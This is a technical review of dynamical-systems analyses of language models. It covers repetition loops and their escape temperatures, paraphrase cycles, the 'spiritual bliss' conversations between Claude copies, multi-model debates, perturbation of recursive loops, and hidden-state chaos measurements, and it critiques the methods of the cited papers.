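A repeating phrase is the simplest candidate for an attractor in generated text. Whether a loop counts as an attractor depends on how hard it is to leave and where the text goes afterwards. Farid's controllers could break exact loops in GPT-2, but most of the resulting text was still repetitive.

### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

Suppose the context is "I love oranges. I love". "Oranges" has already followed "I love" once, so a model gives it a higher probability than it would after "I love" alone. If the model generates "oranges" again, the context contains two examples and the probability of a third rises further. Researchers usually attribute this to induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

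Holtzman and colleagues described this feedback in 2020, and Xu, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a network with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. After one earlier copy, more than 90 per cent of tokens had become more likely. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences that were already likely. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

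The generation loop does not make the feedback inevitable. When Xu and colleagues trained the network further to lower the probability of each successive copy, it repeated itself much less.

In a real model, a repetition loop gets harder to leave as it continues. This was not true of the two-token chain from the Markov analysis, where a long run was no harder to leave than a short one because the chance of repeating depended only on the latest token.

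### The escape law

Farid models leaving a loop as a particle escaping from a potential well, with the logit gap as the barrier height and the temperature as the noise. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) already described a repeated token as a well that deepens, but Farid derives and measures the escape rate.

Take one repeated token and one competitor whose logit is lower by Δ. The softmax gives the competitor the probability

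exp(−Δ/*T*) / (1 + exp(−Δ/*T*))

When Δ is several times larger than *T*, the denominator is close to 1, and the chance of leaving at each step is about exp(−Δ/*T*). With a gap of 3, this is roughly one step in 21 at temperature 1, one in 400 at 0.5, and one in 163,000 at 0.25. The logarithm of the escape probability is about −Δ/*T*, so plotting it against 1/*T* gives a nearly straight line with slope −Δ. The Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates has the same form.

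A sampler can leave a loop of several tokens at any of them, but at low temperatures it usually leaves at the token with the smallest gap. If three tokens have gaps of 5, 4 and 2, about 98 per cent of escapes at temperature 0.5 happen at the third. For a whole cycle, the escape probability approaches *m* exp(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is now the smallest gap in the cycle and *m* is the number of competitors at that distance. In Kramers' formula for a real particle, the factor in front of the exponential depends on the shape of the well because the particle has to diffuse up the slope, whereas a sampler leaves the loop in one step.

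### Measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia

Farid gave GPT-2 and Pythia-160M the openings of 40 sentences and had each model continue them greedily for 320 tokens. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically of 22 or 23 tokens. As long as a text stays in its loop, its context is the same as in the greedy run, so the logits stored during that run give the exact probability of staying in the loop at any temperature, without sampling.

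The slopes of the escape curves differed from the measured gaps by a median of 6.9 per cent in GPT-2 and 5.7 per cent in Pythia. Farid calculated both the slopes and the gaps from the same logits, and the straight line follows from the softmax, so the agreement confirms only that the nearest competitor dominates at low temperatures. He also left out loops that were too easy to escape for him to fit a line.

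The growth of the barrier is a finding about the models, since the softmax doesn't require it. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. For most loops, a curve that levels off fitted the growth better than a straight line or a logarithm, with a median final height of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M.

If the barrier has levelled off, the chance of staying for *N* cycles is about exp(−*N m* exp(−Δ/*T*)). Setting this to one half gives the temperature at which a loop is as likely as not to last that long:

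*T*(half) = Δ / ln(*mN*/ln 2)

Longer text can escape a repetition loop at lower temperatures. In GPT-2, the median escape temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The formula fits this decline closely, but only with a barrier of 7.0 instead of the measured 4.2. The fitted barrier is higher because thousands of unlikely tokens add to the chance of escape at these temperatures.

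Larger models had higher barriers, as Farid found by repeating the analysis on four Pythia models trained on the same text.

| Parameters | Median final barrier | *T*(half), 16 cycles | *T*(half), 256 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The figures for long texts assume that the barrier stops rising. A run of 320 tokens holds only about 14 cycles of a typical loop, and Farid reused the last stored cycle beyond that point. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) followed eleven newer models through up to 200 repeats. They tracked the log-odds of the repeated token, which equal the logit gap when there is one competitor. The log-odds rose steeply at first, and in most models they then kept rising slowly. These curves describe the typical token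 in a loop, while Farid's describe the weakest one, so the two results may be compatible. Still, a slow rise in the barrier could make escape from a long loop considerably harder than Farid's extrapolation suggests.

### When a loop locks

Whether a model can stay in a loop forever under plain softmax sampling depends on how the barrier grows. The chance of never leaving is positive only if the escape probabilities of all future cycles add up to a finite number. Farid proves the outcome for three kinds of growth.

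| Smallest gap in cycle *c* | Outcome with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| Levels off | Escape is certain, but the average wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls |
| Δ₁ + γ ln *c* | The loop may last forever if *T* is below γ; otherwise escape is certain |
| Δ₁ + *b*(*c* − 1), with *b* above zero | The loop may last forever at any temperature |

In the logarithmic case, the escape probability in cycle *c* is proportional to *c*^(−γ/*T*), and the sum over all cycles is finite only when γ/*T* exceeds 1. A commenter proposed an endless run of zeros as a counterexample to Kirchner's first proposition, and that argument also depends on the escape probabilities having a finite sum.

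The last two rows require an unlimited context. With a finite window, the barrier stops rising once the loop fills the window, so escape is certain.

Truncated sampling, however, can make a loop permanent. With a threshold above one half, nucleus sampling keeps only the repeated token once that token's probability reaches the threshold. Chen and Wang call such a position locked, and a loop can never end if every position in it stays locked. If the repeated token has one competitor, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2. GPT-2's loops typically passed that gap by the sixth cycle, although more competitors would delay the lock. Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. A temperature of 0.7 reduces the probability the token needs before scaling, in this case from 0.9 to 0.823.

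The researchers calculated how eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters would behave on 150 repeated passages. With a total of 0.9, 71 to 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every position in the last ten repeats, but none were under plain sampling.

A repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, can make it possible to leave a loop again if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of fixed size *d* only raises the probability at which a position is sure to lock. For a nucleus-sampling total of 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.961 with *d* = 1 and to 0.9945 with *d* = 3, and a strongly reinforced loop can exceed both. A penalty that keeps growing with each repeat eventually breaks any loop whose barrier is bounded.

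In practice, a growing penalty can still fail to stop a loop. DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a popular method, increases the penalty with the length of the repeated passage but restarts the count at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, all of which are common in structured data such as JSON. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61 per cent of the passages that had locked without DRY stayed locked with it. With a colon after every eight, only 0.2 per cent did. Counting the number of repeats as well fixed this problem. In 1,800 texts from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to none. But both methods also suppress repetition that users want. When asked to copy a text several times, two models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time by default and only about 10 per cent with either method.

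### What newer models do

GPT-2 and the Pythia models provide only weak evidence about current chat models, because they are small and were not trained for dialogue, and because Farid sampled from them without the truncation that deployed systems use. A chat model has also learned to end its turn, so it can leave a loop by stopping, which a base model continuing an open-ended passage may rarely do.

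Newer models still loop, especially on structured tasks such as tables, lists and logs. With the settings each model's developers recommend, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 per cent of Chen and Wang's structured tasks and none of their prose tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16 per cent and 7 per cent.

Most of these loops did not depend on truncation. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, 53 of 360 structured texts from Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the default settings. For Llama, the counts were 40 and 54. After 200 repeats, the median chance of escape per cycle under plain sampling ranged from one in 10 to about one in 6,300, depending on the model. At one in 6,300, a loop is effectively permanent in a reply of ordinary length.

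Larger models may enter loops less often, even though their loops are harder to leave. On the same prompts, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5 per cent of texts and Qwen3-4B in 15.6 per cent, though the two models also belong to different generations. Farid's barriers concern only leaving a loop, so they do not contradict the lower rate of entry.

Reasoning models write long texts, which gives them more chances to fall into a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning looped much more than the larger model did. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the smaller models' answers were still longer than the larger model's, so looping was only part of the problem.

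The rechecking that Farid saw in the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B is a looser kind of repetition. The median share of repeated four-token sequences was 34 per cent at a temperature of 0.2 and 24 per cent at 0.6, the temperature the model's developers recommend. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model never looped. Accuracy was higher at 0.6 than at 0.2, but with only 18 problems at each temperature, the difference could be due to chance. The rechecking is easy to see in the texts, though. The escape law does not apply to it, because the law holds only for a context that repeats exactly.

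### Whether the word fits

A loop is periodic only in its recent tokens, because the whole context never recurs. Farid also compared the final hidden state at each token with the one from one cycle earlier. In GPT-2, the median difference fell from 51 per cent of the states' typical length in the first cycle to 1.3 per cent in the twelfth. It then stayed near 1 per cent, so the hidden states almost repeat but keep drifting.

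Whether a repetition loop is an attractor depends on the decoding rule, if the state is a finite window that the loop has filled. Under greedy decoding, the loop is a periodic orbit. Under plain softmax sampling, it is metastable, however long it lasts. With truncation, the loop can be impossible to leave, provided that truncation leaves only the loop's next token at every position.

Even a loop that text never leaves is an attractor only if nearby texts end up in it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured does draw in texts that already contain one or two copies of the repeated passage. But Farid counts a loop as over at the first token that departs from it, as do Chen and Wang, so their escape rates don't show whether the text returns to the loop. A model might change one word and then resume the same sentence. That would fit the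 texts that remained repetitive under Farid's heating controller, and also *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which reports that the internal states of two reasoning models settle into a loop before the text visibly repeats. If there is an attractor here, it may be a broad family of repetitive texts rather than one exact loop.

A direct test would be to replace a word in the latest repetition of an established loop and let the model continue. If most of the resulting texts returned to the original loop, that loop would have a basin of attraction in the ordinary sense. If they settled into different loops instead, only the tendency to repeat would be stable. The result would probably depend on how many repetitions the context already contained, so the test should vary that number.

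## Whether repeated rewriting and model conversations settle

The loops described so far produce one token or one vector per step. A step can also be a whole model call, in which a program gives a model some text, collects the complete reply and builds the next input from it. How the programmer builds that input can matter as much as which model they use.

### Three ways to close the loop

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) treats the model and the update rule as separate parts of the system. Let *X* be the current input and *Y* the model's reply.

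| Loop | Next input | What settling can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | *Y* | The same text, or a short cycle of texts, comes back |
| Append | *X* followed by *Y* | The newest replies stay alike |
| Conversation | *X* followed by *Y*, with a label for the speaker | The turns keep the same topic, style or mood |

When each output replaces the previous text, as in Geng's work on repeated rewriting, the process is a Markov chain whose states are texts, and an exact state can recur. If the program instead appends each output, as in token-by-token generation, the full state cannot recur until the program starts to drop old text. In a conversation, each model receives its partner's words as if a user had written them. If the partners are different models, the rule that produces the next text changes from turn to turn, so a pattern with period two may reflect only whose turn it is.

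### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time replacing the text with its paraphrase. The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. In one sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini wrote "serves as a safeguard to prevent" in round 7, "acts as a protection to stop" in round 8, and the first wording again in round 9.

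The researchers measured how closely each paraphrase matched the one two rounds earlier. They took the edit distance between the two, scaled so that 0 means identical, and subtracted the average from 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high score could come from either a two-step cycle or a fixed point. But when the researchers compared all pairs of rounds, neighbouring texts differed more than texts two rounds apart, as a cycle requires.

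The instruction to paraphrase explains much of the two-step cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the text can't stay the same, but the model can return to the text from the round before, which is already a good paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier text and required the new paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

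The two-step cycle persisted under random switching among four prompts or among four models, and at higher temperatures until the output became nonsense. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. However, the score compares only texts two rounds apart, so a disturbed text could score well even if it drifted slowly through new pairs of wordings instead of returning to its original pair.

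The main experiment also involved little randomness, because the program generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle. Since a paraphrase preserves meaning, sentences with different meanings end in different cycles. If these cycles are attractors, there are very many of them, each with a small basin.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

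Conversations between copies of Claude seem to have a much broader basin. In May 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the card on a "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration, existential questioning, and spiritual/mystical themes".

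In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran these open-ended conversations and set up software to sort them by final topic and mood describes the results. Essentially all of them moved from the philosophy of consciousness to mutual gratitude and then to something like bliss. The messages also dwindled. A transcript in the post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with praying-hands emojis, "Namaste" and notes such as "Perfect stillness". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of conversations follow this course.

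Kyle Fish, who led the welfare assessment in which the pattern appeared, discussed the pattern on a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez. According to Rodriguez, it recurred across experiments and even in conversations that began adversarially. Its recurrence from different starting points is better evidence of an attractor than the high rate alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to a game in which people have an AI system copy a picture repeatedly, until a slight bias in each copy has produced a caricature. Similarly, each copy of Claude may reply slightly more warmly than its partner. If every reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, thirty replies would multiply the warmth by about 17. This is a plausible mechanism for the growth of a bias, but it doesn't explain why the bias is towards mysticism or establish whether the growth depends on having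 a second copy of the same model.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side in favour and the other against. The two sides were the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. The researchers converted each reply to a vector of 384 numbers, subtracted the average vector for its topic, and compared the final replies.

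In self-play, the models' replies started in a shared region, and over the turns each model's replies moved towards their own region. The same happened when neither side had a position to defend, and in selected debates repeated with three random seeds. The regions are therefore unlikely to result from the assigned roles or the choice of seed.

The paper's main measure of separation is much weaker evidence. It divides the mean squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the model's own spread, and treats any value above 1 as separation. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But the mean squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore cannot fall below 1. Two sets with the same centre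 and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The paper does not include this calculation, though it reports other measures of separation in an appendix.

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its self-play endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, so Ko and Geiping call Claude a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano malleable.

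Chance alone can produce positive values on this scale. If a self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's region, the model's next debate will probably end closer to that region, whoever the partner is, and the difference registers as pull. For example, if two models' typical endpoints were one unit apart and each model's endpoints had a random variance of 0.5, a model unaffected by its partner would still score about 0.25. A model whose endpoints vary more from run to run would also look more malleable. Applying the same formula to repeated self-play debates would show how much of the pull is real.

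The content of the replies is better evidence of influence. Another language model rated each turn for eight traits, and Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.33 in self-play on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Other models made more such comments when debating Claude than in self-play. The partners' replies did not become fully alike, however. Across 17 pairs, the final replies in a mixed debate were on average 24 per cent closer together than the two models' self-play endpoints. Some of that closeness is expected because the mixed replies come from the same conversation and the self-play replies do not.

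### How much text it takes to move a loop

Kaplanski tested settled loops by disturbing them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps in an append loop. At step 15, the program inserted between 20 and 400 tokens from a late stage of another run, so that the insertion resembled text the loop might have produced. The experiment had 200 runs for each of eight insertion lengths and 200 without an insertion.

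Kaplanski located each run by converting the last 4,000 characters of the input to a vector and sorting all the vectors into 12 clusters. Two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time because the sampler drew different tokens. That rate is the baseline for judging the effect of any disturbance.

Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed partner. Net switching is raw switching minus the floor. The strict measure of lasting escape counts only runs that change cluster at the insertion and are still in the new cluster at the end.

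| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Lasting escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, redirects half the runs by the raw measure, although the 95 per cent interval is 8.5 to 242 tokens. Far fewer runs escape permanently. When 400 tokens were inserted, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at that point. Of those, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended in some other cluster. By these counts, 56 runs, or 28 per cent, left their original cluster for good, though the figure in the paper's abstract is about 36 per cent.

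Net switching cannot exceed 65.3 points, so it can understate the effect. If every redirected run ended in a different cluster from its partner and the other runs diverged at the usual rate, net switching of 32.3 points would mean that the insertion redirected about half the runs.

The rate of lasting escape also depends heavily on the clustering. At 400 tokens, it was 10 per cent with four clusters and 39.5 per cent with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. It was 27 per cent when Kaplanski used 12 clusters but looked only at the latest reply.

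The amount of text the program kept also made a large difference. It kept only the last 12,000 characters, so the insertion dropped out of the input within 10 to 15 steps and could then affect the run only through the text it had already influenced. When the program kept the whole history, the share of runs that left their original cluster and ended outside it reached 50 per cent at about 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500. On the strict measure, the share fell from 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens to 32 per cent at 2,000, then rose to 41 per cent at 3,000. After another 50 steps, the figures were 53, 46 and 46 per cent, so most of the dip came from the choice of when to stop.

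Nearly every disturbed run of a replace loop switched, because the update rule makes the inserted text the entire next input. This made replace loops look extremely fragile at first, but only 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched when Kaplanski showed the model the insertion for one step and kept the model's own reply as the next input.

In a conversation between a curious user and a helpful assistant, both played by GPT-4o-mini, the raw switching rate was 70 per cent with 20 tokens of off-topic text and 58 per cent with 400 tokens, based on 50 runs each. Because the rate did not rise with the size of the disturbance, the switching could be mostly ordinary divergence. Conversations need their own floor to check this, since the 34.7 per cent floor comes from the append loop.

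### Separating the loop from the model

A precise and repeatable result may still reveal little about the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gives an example from his own work. He arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each token with one chosen from its near neighbours. Below a temperature of about 0.44, the ring froze. The change had the mathematical signature of a known class of phase transitions, and for four months he mistook it for a property of language models.

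At the lowest temperature, line breaks filled 81 of the frozen ring's 96 positions. With a two-token window, Pythia-410M often produced a line break, and line breaks led to more line breaks. Putting a start-of-text token in front of the window cut the share of the most common token from 74 to 24 per cent. The effect also largely disappeared with a three-token window.

Vera Zúñiga proposes changing the loop while keeping the model fixed, then changing the model while keeping the loop fixed. A measurement that changes only with the loop is a property of the loop, and one that changes only with the model can be attributed to the model.

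In his own example, the frozen state required both a narrow window and a model that kept returning to the line break, since GPT-2 medium did not freeze in the same ring. Many measurements will probably depend on such a combination, which the test can reveal, but it cannot attribute the result to either factor alone.

The answer can also depend on which models one compares. Vera Zúñiga measured a Lyapunov exponent from how a one-token difference spread between two rings that used the same random numbers. During the training of Pythia-410M, the exponent rose from −0.02 after 256 steps to 0.19 after 1,000, with the loop unchanged. But it varied by only 0.05 across ten different models, while changing the window and temperature moved it between 0.12 and 0.80. The exponent can therefore be used to track one model's training but is nearly useless for comparing models. The share of the most common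 token ranked the ten models fairly consistently across six versions of the loop.

Vera Zúñiga suggests applying the test to other self-feeding systems but has not done so. By the test's logic, the period of the paraphrase cycle is a property of the task, because it changed with the instruction and stayed at two across models. The strength of the cycle depends on both the task and the model, because it fell when Wang and colleagues asked for more variety in grammar and also varied between models. The self-play regions that Ko and Geiping found are more plausibly properties of the models, because they differed between models in the same debate and remained when the roles changed. Kaplanski's escape rates clearly depend on the memory rule, but how much they depend on the model is unknown, because the only replication used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano.

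### What a control has to include

Each control should remove one part of the loop and keep everything else the same, including the number of steps and the method of measurement.

| Control run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same start with new random draws | The runs differ only by chance |
| The same number of replies, each generated from the original prompt alone | The endpoint is the model's usual style and needs no feedback |
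| The same loop with other models | The loop sends any model to this endpoint |
| The same model with another instruction, opening or memory rule | The endpoint depends on one particular set-up |
| An insertion of equal length but unrelated content | Any interruption would have the same effect |

Kaplanski used several of these, including runs without feedback for the append and replace loops. A conversation has no exact equivalent of a run without feedback, since each turn must answer the one before. But an experimenter could take one side's turns from an old transcript and let the model write only the other side.

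Replacing the partner's lines in the bliss conversations with lines from an ordinary conversation would test the proposed mechanism directly. If Claude still drifted towards gratitude and silence, amplification between two copies could not be the main cause. If the drift disappeared, the next step would be to pair Claude with other models under the same opening. Ko and Geiping's debates cannot settle the question because they used a different task and a different version of Claude.

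## Whether hidden states across tokens form a phase space

To study rewriting and conversation, researchers had to choose a measure of distance between texts. The vectors inside the network seem more natural to work with because they are already lists of numbers, and several groups have plotted them token by token, much as a physicist plots the motion of a pendulum. How informative these plots are depends on whether each point is a complete state.

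A phase space is the set of a system's possible states, each described fully enough to determine the system's future or, if the system is random, the probabilities of its possible futures. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and velocity, so a plot of the angle alone is not a phase space. Jones's soft-token loop has a phase space by design, since each vector determines the next.

### What the newest hidden state leaves out

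In ordinary generation, the final hidden state of the newest token fixes the probabilities of the next token, but not necessarily those of later ones. Each layer has also stored a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and attention reads them at every step. The key affects how much weight the token gets, and the value is what it contributes. Suppose two stories, one about Anna and one about Boris, both end with "Once upon a". The next token is almost certainly "time" in both, and the newest hidden states could be nearly the same. Several tokens later, the model can still get each hero's name from the stored vectors.

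Jaca and colleagues accept this point. Their equation for the dynamics uses the hidden states of every token in the window. At one layer of their model, that is 3,096 × 1,536, or about 4.8 million numbers. Their plots follow only the newest token's hidden state, which has 1,536 numbers. They found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning, so they mostly compare stretches of 16 tokens.

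When a measurement leaves out some of a system's variables, a standard remedy is to combine several successive measurements. Two successive angles of a pendulum give its speed, for example, and a theorem by Floris Takens extends the idea to many deterministic systems. But a language model can use a name from thousands of tokens earlier, so 16 tokens may be far too few. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, joined successive vectors of next-token log-probabilities and found that their estimate of dimension hardly changed. This makes the estimate more reliable, but it doesn't establish that one vector is a complete state.

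A hidden state also follows a path through the layers while the model processes a single token. This path ends after a few dozen steps, and the rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights, so the term "attractor" applies only loosely. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) displaced hidden states at different layers and found that they returned closer to their usual path after a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23 than after one at the start. The paper suggests that the network corrects its own errors, but a later displacement also has fewer layers in which to grow.

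### Nearby runs in a small reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding on prompts such as a request for a review of spacecraft propulsion. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting runs.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first. While they did, the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent. Once the runs chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. Exponential curves fitted these data poorly. The paper gives no value for the largest exponent and says that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate.

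An exponent fitted across such a jump mostly measures the time before the jump. If the distance stays at 0.001 and then jumps to 0.5 at token 20, the average growth rate is ln(500)/20, or 0.31 per token. If it jumps at token 100, the rate is 0.062. The distance did not grow exponentially in either case. Jaca and colleagues sensibly propose reporting the time until the first different token instead.

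They interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos in a discrete system. The behaviour before the jump supports occasional branching more than chaos, as the rounding experiments also did. Under chaos, the gap should widen while the tokens still agree, but here it often narrowed. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the distance at the final layer may not reflect differences in the stored keys and values.

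The distance grew more smoothly when the researchers compared vectors for whole sentences. Averaging alone can cause this, since a sudden jump averaged over 16 tokens becomes a ramp 16 steps long. Rounding may also contribute to the divergence, because the disturbances are close to the precision limits of 16-bit arithmetic. Repeating the runs in 32-bit arithmetic would test whether rounding contributes.

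The researchers also limited how far back attention could reach.

| Attention window | What happened to nearby runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large | They diverged after a delay |

With a one-token attention window, no information about the disturbed prompt can reach later positions. With an intermediate window, the disturbed prompt leaves the window while both runs are still producing the same tokens. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth. Attention must carry the disturbance, since nothing else connects different positions, but this doesn't show that the disturbance grows exponentially.

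The intermediate case limits how long a disturbance can last without changing a token. If attention reaches back *w* tokens, counting the current one, a disturbance can move forward at most *w* − 1 positions in each layer. With 28 layers and a window of 16, it must disappear within 420 tokens if both runs keep producing the same text.

### Which parts of the network amplify a disturbance

Jaca and colleagues calculated how each part of a layer responds to a tiny change in its input and found the same pattern in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

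| Part | Effect on a small change |
|---|---|
| Attention | Stretches some directions in every layer |
| Feed-forward block, which processes each position separately | Stretches some directions in every layer, and a random direction on average in all but the first few |
| Normalisation, which rescales the vector | Removes any change in the vector's length and divides the rest by the vector's size |
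| Residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output | Carries the change past the block |

Attention can pass on a change in two ways. It averages the altered vectors, which cannot amplify the change beyond what the layer's fixed weight matrices do. The change also alters the attention weights, and only this second effect is nonlinear.

Chaos requires stretching in some direction, but stretching alone is not enough because later steps can undo it, as they do on the attracting loops in Jones's map. Jaca and colleagues therefore also followed a disturbance through whole layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, its size was nearly proportional to its original size (the fitted exponent was 0.993), so one pass through the network multiplies small changes by a roughly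 fixed factor.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, report nearly the opposite pattern in a 40-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They changed one entry of a hidden state while the model processed "Cats are animals", and calculated a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", the logarithm of the ratio of the resulting change to the original one. Shallow layers mostly had negative exponents and deep layers positive ones.

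The two results may differ because Li and colleagues classify each entry of the vector separately. If a change of size δ in one entry becomes a change of δ/10 in all 5,120 entries, every exponent is negative, even though the change in the whole vector is about 7 times larger (√5,120/10). They also found that hidden vectors grow by about 8 per cent per layer in the deeper part of the network, so a change that grew only at the same rate would count as divergence.

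In a second test, they set the smallest 5 per cent of activations in every layer to zero, and accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But a test of initial conditions would make one small change at the start and leave the rule for updating the state unchanged, whereas this intervention alters the computation at every layer.

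### Recurrence and dimension

A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which a trajectory was in nearly the same state. Periodic motion gives long diagonal lines, and noise gives scattered dots. In chaotic motion, the trajectory stays near its earlier path for a while and then leaves it, so the diagonals are short. Jaca and colleagues found scattered dots at the first layer and many short diagonals at the last layer.

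Ordinary writing also produces short diagonals, because phrases recur and then continue differently. The researchers noticed that lists produce grids, and a change of topic ends a block. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found recurrences at several scales while a model was only reading an encyclopedia article about Newton's philosophy. A human wrote the article, so these recurrences cannot be evidence that the model's own generation is chaotic.

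The correlation dimension quantifies recurrence. Let *S*(ε) be the share of pairs of states closer than ε. If *S*(ε) is proportional to ε^*d* for small ε, the dimension is *d*. Halving ε halves the number of close pairs on a line (*d* = 1) and quarters it on a surface (*d* = 2). Chaotic attractors often have a dimension that is not a whole number.

| Text, as read by a model | Correlation dimension |
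|---|---|
| Explicitly repetitive text | 1.8 |
| Programs | about 5 |
| Encyclopedia articles | about 6.5 |
| Randomly shuffled text | usually above 10 |

These figures from Du and Tanaka-Ishii make the dimension a promising measure of how varied a text is. They are weak evidence of a deterministic attractor, because random processes can also have a finite dimension.

Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as an indicator of structure and give no number for it. In their tests, the structure at the last layer was visible under greedy decoding but not at a temperature of 0.6, and they conclude that randomness suppresses the chaos. Repetition could also explain the difference, because reasoning models loop more at low temperatures and repeated text has a low dimension.

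Short texts limit these estimates further. A trajectory of 3,096 tokens has about 4.8 million pairs of states. In a space of dimension *d*, reducing the distance tenfold divides the number of close pairs by 10^*d*, so only about one pair remains when *d* is about 6.7, or 4.7 for a run of 300 tokens. Higher estimates have to be fitted over less than a tenfold range of distances, where many curves look like power laws.

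### A map fitted to one coordinate

In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) reduce the hidden state to a single number, *x_n*. They generated texts of up to 300 tokens with the base model Llama-3.1-70B, using one prompt at 14 temperatures. They then drew a line from the average hidden state of the least repetitive quarter of the texts to that of the most repetitive quarter. *x_n* is the hidden state's position along this line when the model is about to choose its next token.

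In 140 new texts, the average of *x_n* predicted repetition with a rank correlation of 0.93. Much of this correlation exists because temperature affects both, but it was still 0.57 after the researchers controlled for temperature. Pushing the hidden states along the direction during generation also made the text more repetitive. All these texts continue the same prompt, so the direction might not work for other prompts.

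For the dynamics, Johnson and colleagues propose

*x*_{*n*+1} ≈ *a* + *b x_n* − *c x_n*³ + κ *x*_{*n*−1} + noise

The cubic term is important for the theory. Without the noise, *a* and κ, the map has fixed points at 0 and ±√((*b* − 1)/*c*) when *b* is greater than 1. With *b* = 1.2 and *c* = 0.2, the outer two, at 1 and −1, are stable, so repetitive and varied text would each have an attractor. If the cubic term is also removed, the map has at most one isolated fixed point.

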